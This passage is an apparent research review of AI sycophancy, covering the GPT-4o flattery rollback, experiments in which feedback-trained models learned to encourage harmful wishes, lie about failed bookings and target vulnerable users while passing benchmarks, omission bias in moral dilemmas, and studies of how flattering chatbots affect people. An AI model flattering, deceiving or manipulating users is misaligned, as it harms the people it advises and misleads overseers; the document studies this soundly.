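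The errors in this experiment were factual, and Wen and colleagues identified them with an answer key. A reply to the man about his sister could likewise excuse him while avoiding the obvious signs of a bad excuse, such as insulting her. RLHF might therefore teach a model to write excuses that are harder to recognize as bad, but the experiment did not test this.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT was using. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began returning users to the earlier version on April 28. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported that about 500 million people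 were using ChatGPT each week and attributed the model's behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

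An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the ratings signal scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest reply scores 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points higher overall. At 40%, it scores 0.2 points lower, even though neither signal has changed and the main signal still makes up 60% of the reward. The preference reverses when the weight on ratings passes one third.

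OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model handled memory and gave it fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The episode therefore supports the idea that ratings contributed to the sycophancy, but we can't tell from it how much.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The model also did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations of its behavior, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The same thing happened in the earlier example of a rare blind spot, where judged scores rose steadily while true value fell.

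OpenAI reversed course quickly after two days of monitoring, including user feedback, showed that something was wrong. People may approve of a flattering reply to their own question and still object when they notice that the chatbot flatters everyone. A bias this noticeable is easier to correct than one that affects only a few conversations.

### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies how such a hidden bias could arise. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model held conversations with another language model, which played the user and rated them. The researchers then trained the first model to write more replies like the highly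 rated ones and fewer like the others. They repeated these rounds until the ratings stopped improving.

The conversations took place in four settings. In the first, a user told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage these users and even to advise them on how to proceed. In the second, the user wanted to book something, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

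In the third setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. By design, simulated users who tried it enjoyed it and were then inclined to give better ratings, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and the model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme opinions.

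The starting model rarely behaved badly in most of these settings, and new behavior arose during training only through random sampling. But harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. This supports the earlier suggestion that repeated training can produce replies too rare for a single round of selection to find.

In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by dividing users into two groups. Users whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot rewarded it for encouraging their harmful wishes, while those whose descriptions implied independence rewarded sound advice. Even when the first group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful wishes while behaving properly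 with everyone else. The effect showed little sign of fading at smaller percentages, and it didn't depend on describing the vulnerable users as gullible.

The 98% of users who like sound advice couldn't prevent this, because their ratings discourage harmful replies to them but don't affect how the model treats anyone it can distinguish from them. Suppose that each user gives 1 for a reply they like and 0 for one they don't, and that the other 2% like only encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice earns an average of 0.98, and one that encourages everyone earns 0.02. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it likes earns 1.00, which a developer who watched the average would see as a small improvement over sound advice for everyone.

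Standard tests also often missed the harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores often differed little or not at all from the original model's. When 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference, presumably because the benchmark questions contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful behavior.

Two attempts to prevent the problem also had limited success. Mixing in conventional safety data did not help much, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using a language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting it replaced false claims that bookings had succeeded with subtler attempts to discourage users from booking.

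Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified encouraging a harmful wish by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and it often justified deceiving the user on the same grounds. This looks more like deliberate manipulation than anything in best-of-n sampling. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and the researchers think the model may have absorbed the excuses it gave to users. They call the pattern motivated reasoning, after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do.

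The main limit of the experiment is that the researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward encouragement to steal, so the results don't show how many real people would do so. They acknowledge that the setting in which users enjoy the harmful choice is unrealistic, and that they ran no tests with real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. The experiment shows only that if some users reliably reward harmful replies, and the conversation contains clues about who they are, this kind of training can teach a model to identify them. The result was similar for Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model.

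Users also make different kinds of mistakes. A user who believes a false booking confirmation has made an error of fact, and someone who welcomes encouragement to relapse shows weak self-control. Users who approve of encouragement to steal or hurt people come closest to moral error, because the harm falls on others. The training used only the ratings, so it did not distinguish between these mistakes.

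### Ratings from real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns among real users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They analyzed about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They used language models to classify the conversations and summarize groups of them, so that researchers didn't have to read people's private messages. They looked for what they called disempowerment potential, meaning situations in which a chatbot could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

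Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

The category closest to moral judgment covers users who let the chatbot make value judgments for them. Typically, a user asks "am I wrong?" or "who is right?", and the chatbot judges the user's conduct or someone else's character. Some replies divided blame by percentage, and others called a user's partner toxic or narcissistic. Users nearly always asked for these judgments and seldom challenged them.

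However, this category measures dependence on the chatbot, and people can depend on correct verdicts. If the man had asked Claude whether he was wrong and accepted a simple "yes", the exchange might have counted as a mild case, and repeated requests like this could have made it moderate. Sharma, McCain and colleagues chose this approach because they think people should discover their own values. They may be right, but we can't learn from a study of dependence how often Claude's moral verdicts were mistaken.

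To see what users approve of, the researchers examined 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80% of the ratings were positive, but the share was higher for conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorted beliefs, value judgments or actions. This pattern was consistent across subjects. Training on these ratings alone would therefore tend to encourage such conversations.

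The comparison doesn't show that people preferred the risky replies to safer ones, because each user rated only the conversation they had. Someone who asks for help during a breakup may be more grateful than someone who asks for help fixing code, whatever the chatbot says. The consistency across subjects makes this less likely to be the full explanation. The people who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

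The researchers then looked for signs that a distortion had occurred. When users had adopted a false belief and acted on it, the share of positive ratings was again above average. In the December conversations, most such users still held the belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. These were mainly errors of fact, but they are good evidence that people can reward a chatbot for a mistake they haven't noticed.

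Ratings were well below average when there were signs that the chatbot had distorted a user's actions or value judgments. This follows largely from how the classifier defined distortion. It counted a distorted action only if the user expressed regret or resentment, or recognized that the action didn't reflect their own judgment, and it used similar signs for value judgments. People who regret following a chatbot's advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. Anyone who was misled and never realized it would be missing from this group, so the low ratings don't show that people are good at catching these distortions.

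The low user rating for distorted value judgments has another problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues report this rating, yet they also say they found no evidence of actual value judgment distortion. The lack of evidence appears to refer to the December sample, while the rating comes from the larger set of rated conversations. But according to an appendix, when the researchers were developing the classifier for this category, they could not find a single positive example to check it against. The conversations it flagged in the rated set may therefore include false alarms, so the rating deserves little weight.

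A further experiment tested whether a reward model had learned the users' preference. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited a distorting reply, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected among them with a standard reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. Increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 32 did not change the rate of distorting replies much.

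This null result counts against the idea that optimization always makes such problems worse. Users tended to give these conversations a thumbs-up, but a reward model with broader training did not score the corresponding replies much higher. It didn't penalize them either, so searching harder for high-scoring replies gave users no extra protection. The optimization pressure was fairly light, with a KL of at most 2.5, and the language model that classified the replies was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect.

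The label again covers replies that contain no moral error. In one example, a parent asks whether to give a screaming three-year-old ten more minutes of television. Both replies advise holding firm. The reward model gave 1.25 to the reply that issues instructions and 0.56 to the one that adds that the parent knows the child best. Here the model may simply have rewarded clear advice to someone in a hurry.

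Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion also became more common in the rated data over the year, especially after May 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Sharma, McCain and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any one cause.

### A bias toward doing nothing

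Sycophancy varies with the user's views, but a model could also acquire a moral bias that affects its answers to every user, such as the omission bias psychologists have found in people. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. When the greater good conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than people did. A second study, with 490 participants, found the same bias. It also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

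*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured omission bias with a larger set of paired dilemmas. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car and it lies badly injured on the road. A friend traveling with you knows how to put it down humanely.

| Situation | Question | If the model answers "no" | If the model answers "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend is waiting for your decision | Will you have your friend euthanize the deer? | The deer keeps suffering | The deer dies quickly |
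| The friend will go ahead unless you intervene | Will you stop your friend? | The deer dies quickly | The deer keeps suffering |

If a model's answers depend only on what happens to the deer, it should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Two "no" answers count as omission bias, because the model chose inaction both times even though inaction leads to opposite outcomes in the two questions. Two "yes" answers count as action bias. The omission bias rate is the share of pairs that receive two "no" answers.

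Across eight models and 218 pairs, the rate ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B. In each of three model families, the larger model did better than the smaller one, with the rate falling from 55.0% to 29.8% for Gemma, from 49.1% to 11.0% for Llama, and from 27.4% to 16.5% for Qwen. Three comparisons are too few to establish a general rule, and models in the same family can differ in training as well as size.

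The two closed models in the main test, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are old. Lee and colleagues also tested five others, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (17.9%), Grok 4.3 (11.9%) and GPT-4o (6.0%). The bias persisted in some later models, but stronger systems have since appeared, and their rates may differ because the bias declined with model size.

A model with a low rate of omission bias can still judge inconsistently. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest omission bias of the original eight models but the highest action bias, answering "yes" to both questions in 22.7% of pairs. Asking the models to reason step by step cut the average omission bias rate from 30% to 14% but raised action bias from 6% to 14%. Asking them to imagine the reversed situation before giving a final answer raised omission bias to 57%. Lee and colleagues suspect that once a model's initial answer favors inaction, the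 model generates reasons to support it.

To select difficult dilemmas, the researchers had a language model answer each one from five philosophical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and kept those where at least two perspectives consistently favored opposite outcomes. The eight models' average omission bias rate was 30% on the selected pairs, compared with about 17% on pairs drawn at random from the full set of 657. This fits the earlier suggestion that mistakes are more common where people are torn.

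Two "no" answers may not always indicate a mistake. Someone could think that the decision belongs to the friend, and so neither ask for the deer's death nor prevent it. The study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder also brings out a flaw in the test. Inaction always corresponds to "no", so a model with no view about acting but a habit of answering "no" would get the worst possible score. Questions in which "yes" sometimes meant doing nothing would distinguish this habit from a preference for inaction.

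Neither kind of bias necessarily comes from human approval. In the version of their study published in PNAS in 2025, Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot, and attributed the biases to that fine-tuning. But fine-tuning usually includes training on example replies and safety training as well as training on ratings. A model could learn to advise against acting because raters slightly prefer cautious advice and training amplifies that preference, or because its developers trained it to refuse dangerous requests and it generalizes that training too broadly. Lee and colleagues did not compare stages of training. Separating these explanations would require testing the same model before and after training on ratings alone, and checking whether the raters had favored inaction.

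## Does agreeable AI advice make people's moral judgment worse?

Flattery from a chatbot does little harm to people who discount it. The man who kept his sister waiting might enjoy hearing that he was right and still apologize. Two large experiments from 2026 measured how agreeable advice affects people, and their results seem to conflict. In one, people who discussed a quarrel with a flattering chatbot felt more in the right and less willing to make amends. In the other, an agreeable chatbot drew people away from the choices they had been leaning toward.

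### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues ran three tests. In one, which used 2,000 forum posts, the models approved of posters judged to be in the wrong 51% of the time. The other two used 3,027 everyday requests for advice and 6,560 statements about possibly harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. Of the responses that explicitly approved or disapproved of a harmful act, 47% approved.

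The article's headline figure, that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, is a difference in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* presented it as a relative increase, telling readers that a chatbot is 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm their point of view. On the everyday requests, people's replies affirmed the action 39% of the time, and the article's chart labels each model with its difference from that baseline. The differences average 48 points (the article's summary gives 49), so the models' rate was about 87%, more than twice the human rate. A rate 49% higher than 39% would be 58%. The chart labels the forum posts the same way, and the human rate there is zero, so no percentage increase could produce the models' 51%.

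The 87% excludes replies that neither approved nor disapproved. The typical model explicitly approved or disapproved in response to only 885 of the 3,027 requests, so its rate covers less than a third of its answers.

The result also depends on which people the models are compared with. According to an earlier version of the article by Cheng and colleagues, the human answers came from professional advice columnists and the writers of top-voted Reddit replies, who are strangers to the person asking. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Meng (2026) agreed that training on user preference predictably produces sycophancy but raised questions about method. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's main concern, that such baselines may not reflect real social life, where people flatter each other too.

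In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues defended comparing chatbots with people who have no stake in the conflict, because users often see chatbots as neutral outsiders. They added that judgments from online crowdworkers gave similar results, and left open how friends would compare. Strangers are a better choice than friends for detecting moral error, since agreement among people with no stake is one of the few tests available. If friends were just as flattering, the chatbots' behavior would be less unusual, but that wouldn't show that the man was right.

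### What flattering replies did to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas adapted from posts on the forum. Forum members had blamed the poster in each case, but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had supposedly done, and wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma. They rated, from 1 to 7, how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their behavior. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a flattering or a critical chatbot.

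The table shows how far the average rating after flattery was above or below the average after criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or a machinelike reply | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dilemma, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about the participant's own conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

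These figures imply that participants in the first experiment rated how much they were in the right at about 3.3 on average after criticism and 5.3 after flattery, on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who got the critical response apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the flattering one.

Flattery made judgment worse in the imagined dilemmas, if we go by what uninvolved people think, because the forum had already found the poster at fault. The live conversations are harder to assess because no outsider heard both sides and, according to the earlier version of the article, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts in which people's beliefs could shift. Some participants were probably in the right. Still, the researchers assigned people to chatbots at random, and the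 two groups came away with different views of similar quarrels. At least one group must have misjudged its conduct on average, though we can't tell which from the ratings.

Flattery affected people's judgments about equally whether the tone was warm or machinelike. Participants trusted a reply more if they thought a person had written it, but flattery influenced them just as much when they thought it came from an AI. The effect was stronger among those who saw the adviser as objective, and participants often described the flattering chatbots as objective, fair or honest. Flattering replies may have influenced people partly because they were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

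People also rated the flattering chatbot's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted its competence and integrity 6% to 9% more, and were about 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions.

### An experiment that points the other way

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether an agreeable chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already favor. They recruited about 1,500 Americans and used 30 decision tasks, most of them standard in economics, such as dividing savings between a bank account and a stock fund. Eight of the tasks had a moral or social side. In one, participants decided how much of a contest winner's $3 prize to give to the loser, knowing there was a 75% chance that performance had decided the contest and a 25% chance that a coin flip had.

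Each participant did ten tasks. They first said which way they were leaning, for example toward giving the loser more or less. They were then randomly assigned to decide without a chat, after a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after a few minutes with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measures. Of the arguments it mentioned, 62% supported the participant's leaning, and it tended to agree with participants and flatter them in all 30 tasks. In a conversation about the contest prize, for example, the participant leaned toward giving the loser less. The chatbot said that this made sense, but it also asked twice how much the possibility of a coin flip should count. The participant eventually gave 50 cents.

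Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices that were on average 1.03 standard deviations apart. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, they were 0.22 standard deviations closer together, about a fifth of the gap, and both sides moved by similar amounts. The more sycophantic chatbot, which supported the participant's leaning in 77% of its arguments, almost eliminated this beneficial convergence, but it did not leave people detectably further apart than having no chat.

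The researchers also described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. 82.3% of them predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart, and only 10% predicted a convergence as large as the one that occurred. The survey asked about sycophancy first, which may have made the experts more pessimistic.

It is less clear that the chatbot had this effect on moral choices. To compare kinds of task, Conlon and Schwardmann used a slightly different measure, which replaced either-or choices with people's confidence in them. On this measure, the gap shrank by 0.16 standard deviations in the other tasks and by 0.07 in the moral ones. That difference could easily be due to chance, so they report no reliable difference between moral and other tasks. But the 0.07 reduction could also be due to chance, since its margin of error runs from a reduction of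 about 0.21 to an increase of about 0.07. The experiment gives no sign that agreeable advice made people's moral choices more extreme, and only weak evidence that it made them less extreme.

Convergence also doesn't show that people's judgment improved. If someone planned to give the loser half the prize but gives a quarter after the chat, they have moved toward the other side, but we can't say that their decision is better, because the moral tasks had no answer key. In tasks with a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations.

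### Why the results differ

Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with no chatbot, which could account for much of the conflict between their findings. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, people's average rating of being in the right was about 4.2 after criticism and 5.2 after flattery. If their rating would have been 5.2 without any advice, then flattery had no effect and criticism made them more self-critical. If it would have been 4.2, the whole difference came from flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

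A later experiment does include a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,099 people discuss conflicts with either a sycophantic chatbot or one whose replies the model had edited in a second pass to remove validating language. After a single conversation, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other party no more than the rest did, and were no worse at taking the other party's perspective. This suggests that some of the difference Cheng and colleagues measured came from the critical replies. But people can feel more in the right without blaming the other party more, so measuring blame doesn't settle whether flattery makes them feel that way.

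The subject matter also differed. People have more at stake when they judge their own past behavior than when they decide about an anonymous contest. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people converged more when the chatbot mentioned more facts and more opposing arguments, which suggests that information caused much of the convergence. A chatbot can explain the rules or work out the payoffs of a set task, but in a quarrel it has only the user's account, and the man is unlikely to present his sister's case well.

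Another difference is that Conlon and Schwardmann recorded choices, most with real money at stake, while Cheng and colleagues relied mainly on ratings of beliefs and intentions. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked people how sure they were that their initial leaning was correct. The more sycophantic chatbot moved the two sides 0.12 standard deviations further apart on this question, but left their choices about as far apart as they were without a chat. Rating how right you were in a quarrel is more like rating your confidence than making a choice. Flattery might therefore make people surer of themselves without changing what they do, although the messages with fewer apologies are some evidence that it affects behavior too.

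Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to be agreeable and adjust for it. Someone used to hearing six supporting arguments out of ten would then not be particularly encouraged by six, and would take four as a warning. A chatbot could mislead such people only if it was more flattering than they expected. This fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users.

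The same allowance doesn't seem to work well in quarrels. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Compared with people who saw no banner, they trusted the chatbot slightly less and thought it less objective, but they felt about as much in the right and were no more willing to repair the relationship. The margins of error allow for a small benefit, of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt, but the warning was not enough to cancel the influence of the flattery.

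A decisive experiment would use people's own current quarrels. Researchers would ask each person who was at fault, then randomly assign them to an ordinary chatbot, a flattering one, a critical one or none. A panel with no stake in the quarrel would read both parties' accounts and decide who was at fault. A few weeks later, the other party would report whether they had received an apology. If people the panel blamed felt more in the right and apologized less after using an ordinary chatbot than after using none, then agreeable advice would be making moral judgment worse. If they instead moved toward the panel's verdict, Conlon and Schwardmann's result would extend to quarrels. The critical chatbot group would show how much of the effect found by Cheng and colleagues came from criticism.

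### Three weeks of agreeable advice

One conversation with a chatbot may not show the effects of regular use, so Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose topics involving possibly unwise acts, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone, because uncritical approval of these could do real damage.

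By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They spent no less time with other people, but they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The researchers attribute much of this lower satisfaction to users comparing the people in their lives with the chatbot, which made them feel nearly as well understood. A separate experiment with 592 people is consistent with this. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem, and felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough.

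The effects are small, and the researchers had planned the satisfaction measure as exploratory. None of these outcomes is a moral judgment. Sycophancy had no detectable effect on intellectual humility, the outcome closest to willingness to admit a mistake. The likelier risk is indirect. In a family quarrel, correction comes mainly from other people, and a man who feels he has talked enough about the problem may never hear what his sister or friends think of it. The advice he gets instead may also be worse, since the sycophantic chatbot's advice was less considerate of others and more focused on the user than the other chatbots' advice.

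We don't know how long any change in moral judgment would last, because Cheng and colleagues measured people's judgments right after the reply or conversation. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a small experiment in which 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. The ratings moved in the intended direction, toward either strictness or leniency, and the shift was larger two weeks later. Participants did not notice that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and found it no more convincing than a control chatbot that didn't change ratings. The persuasive chatbot argued for a position instead of adopting the user's, so the experiment isn't evidence about sycophancy, but it gives some reason to doubt that the influence of a short chat wears off by the next day.

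### Do users want more flattery?

If users always preferred the more flattering of two chatbots, selecting chatbots for user approval would keep making them more flattering. Experiments that let people compare chatbots, or that randomly assign people to different ones, are better evidence of whether users have this preference than thumbs-up ratings of single conversations.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with each of three unlabeled chatbots, then pick the one they would most like to keep talking to. Participants picked the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot more often called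 its advice the most objective.

Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, found a slight preference for the ordinary chatbot over the more sycophantic one. Participants rated the sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points lower out of 5 for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later task, a choice that had real consequences for some of them.

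The two findings are compatible, because the ordinary chatbot in the second experiment was already sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues offered people a choice between agreement and no agreement, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary agreement with stronger agreement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) covered the whole range in one experiment. It assigned 200 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard. One version had no special instructions, one put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees.

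People rated the accurate version lower than the ordinary one by 0.78 points out of 5 for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary one on any of these, though users were discussing policy and not their own quarrels. The sycophantic versions did behave quite differently from the ordinary one in separate tests. One test described the same conflict first from one person's side and then from the other's. The ordinary version told both people that they were not at fault in 25% of cases, and the most sycophantic version did so in 63%. An increase that large mostly reflects siding with whoever is asking, although both people can occasionally be blameless.

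So the average user seems to dislike a chatbot that withholds agreement, but not to care whether it agrees more than chatbots already do. Developers' choices fit this pattern. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models, including leading ones from September 2026, and all of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But the models showed no trend toward greater sycophancy after 2024, and none was as sycophantic as the version instructed to boost people's confidence. On this evidence, competition for approval is more likely to keep sycophancy near its present level than to raise it without limit. But a minority of users may want much more agreement than the average user does, and a model might learn to single them out, as in the experiment with simulated users.

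It is still unclear whether people dislike the disagreement itself or the way chatbots express it. Naveed and Fain didn't separate the two, but their accurate version fell furthest behind on respect, which suggests that manner mattered. Cheng and colleagues varied warmth separately from flattery. A warm style reduced flattering replies' advantage in trust in the adviser's integrity, but not in rated quality or people's willingness to return. Making an honest chatbot kinder might therefore recover some of the trust it had lost, but perhaps not all of the approval.

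## Does aiming at wellbeing instead of approval avoid the problem?

People sometimes approve of advice that does them no good. An obvious remedy is for the developer to measure how well users' lives go and train the system to improve that instead of approval. The man who kept his sister waiting may give a flattering reply the highest rating. But if the two of them stop speaking over the following year, his life has probably become worse, and a good measure of his wellbeing would show this even if he never connected the rift with the reply.

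To build such a measure, the developer needs an account of what makes a life go well, and philosophers offer three main kinds. Hedonists think it is pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists think it is getting what you want. Others list goods, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, that benefit people whether or not they want or enjoy them. In everyday life these accounts mostly agree, since people want friends and enjoy having them. But a strong optimizer can produce outcomes that score well on one account and badly on the others, because it will find the easiest way to score well on whichever one it has.

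### Cheap ways to score well

Suppose the target is pleasure, which the developer estimates by asking the man each evening how he feels. The system could help him make up with his sister. It could also convince him that she was never worth the trouble and keep him amused, which might be easier and produce equally good ratings.

Reports of feeling better can be hard to interpret even when nobody is optimizing for them. Most of the young adults with AI partners interviewed for the study *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said the relationship had improved their wellbeing. One man had relied on medication to cope with anxiety and exams. He said his companion helped him manage stress, partly by suggesting physical activities, and that he then stopped the medication and his therapy. He may well be better off, but he would have reported feeling good on the day he quit whether or not quitting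 was wise.

A desire account blocks some of this, because most people don't want to be distracted into happiness. But a desire can be satisfied either by changing the world to fit it or by changing the desire to fit the world. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster used the term adaptive preferences for wants that shrink, without the person noticing, to fit what is available. The economist Amartya Sen used them as an objection to measuring welfare by satisfaction. People in lasting hardship often learn to expect little, so a survey can make severe deprivation look mild. In one of Sen's examples, from Bengal just after the famine of 1943, nearly half of widowers described their health as poor or indifferent but hardly any widows did, although widows there were especially deprived.

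Poverty shaped those expectations without anyone intending it, but an optimizer could lower people's expectations because doing so raises its score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction may do better by soothing her worries than by encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt, and she is truly satisfied.

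Not every adaptation is a loss. Someone who can no longer run may learn to love swimming, and Elster made an exception for people who deliberately reshape their own desires. A developer could try to count only the desires that people formed for themselves, but would need a way to recognize them.

A list of goods blocks both tricks, since neither contentment nor low expectations will give the man his sister back. But the goods on a list are hard to measure. A system scored on promoting friendship might count the messages people exchange, and could raise the count by writing the messages itself. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that some users of Claude had sent people messages the chatbot had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". If one chatbot drafts the man's apology and another drafts his sister's reply, the count goes up even if neither has forgiven the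 other. A list also makes its author's errors harder to correct, because if the man protests that some item does nothing for him, the author can answer that it benefits him whatever he thinks.

A friendship that exists only in the message count is a failure under an objective list theory of wellbeing, but a hedonist can't call induced contentment a failure. If pleasure is all that matters, a man who is just as happy without his sister has lost nothing. Anyone who thinks he has lost something needs a reason to reject hedonism, and the usual reason is the intuition that a life of simulated pleasure in Nozick's experience machine would lack something important.

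### Would you plug in?

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. Once inside, they would believe their experiences were real. Weijers (2013) put the question to 79 students in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, and 84% preferred reality. Those students seem to care about something besides how their lives feel, and philosophers long treated this preference as a decisive objection to hedonism. On this view, a system that supplies only pleasant experiences leaves out part of what makes a life good.

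When Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could leave, the share choosing reality dropped to 13%, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. This suggests that people mainly prefer whatever life they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias.

The 13% is much weaker evidence than it looks. Weijers points out that it represents three of 24 students, all of whom answered a version of the question in which real life meant being a prisoner in a maximum-security prison. That gave them a strong reason to stay in the machine. In another version, which said only that real life would be nothing like the life they knew, 59% chose to stay. That is still far more than the 16% who chose the machine in Nozick's scenario, although the samples were small and the two scenarios were put to different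 students.

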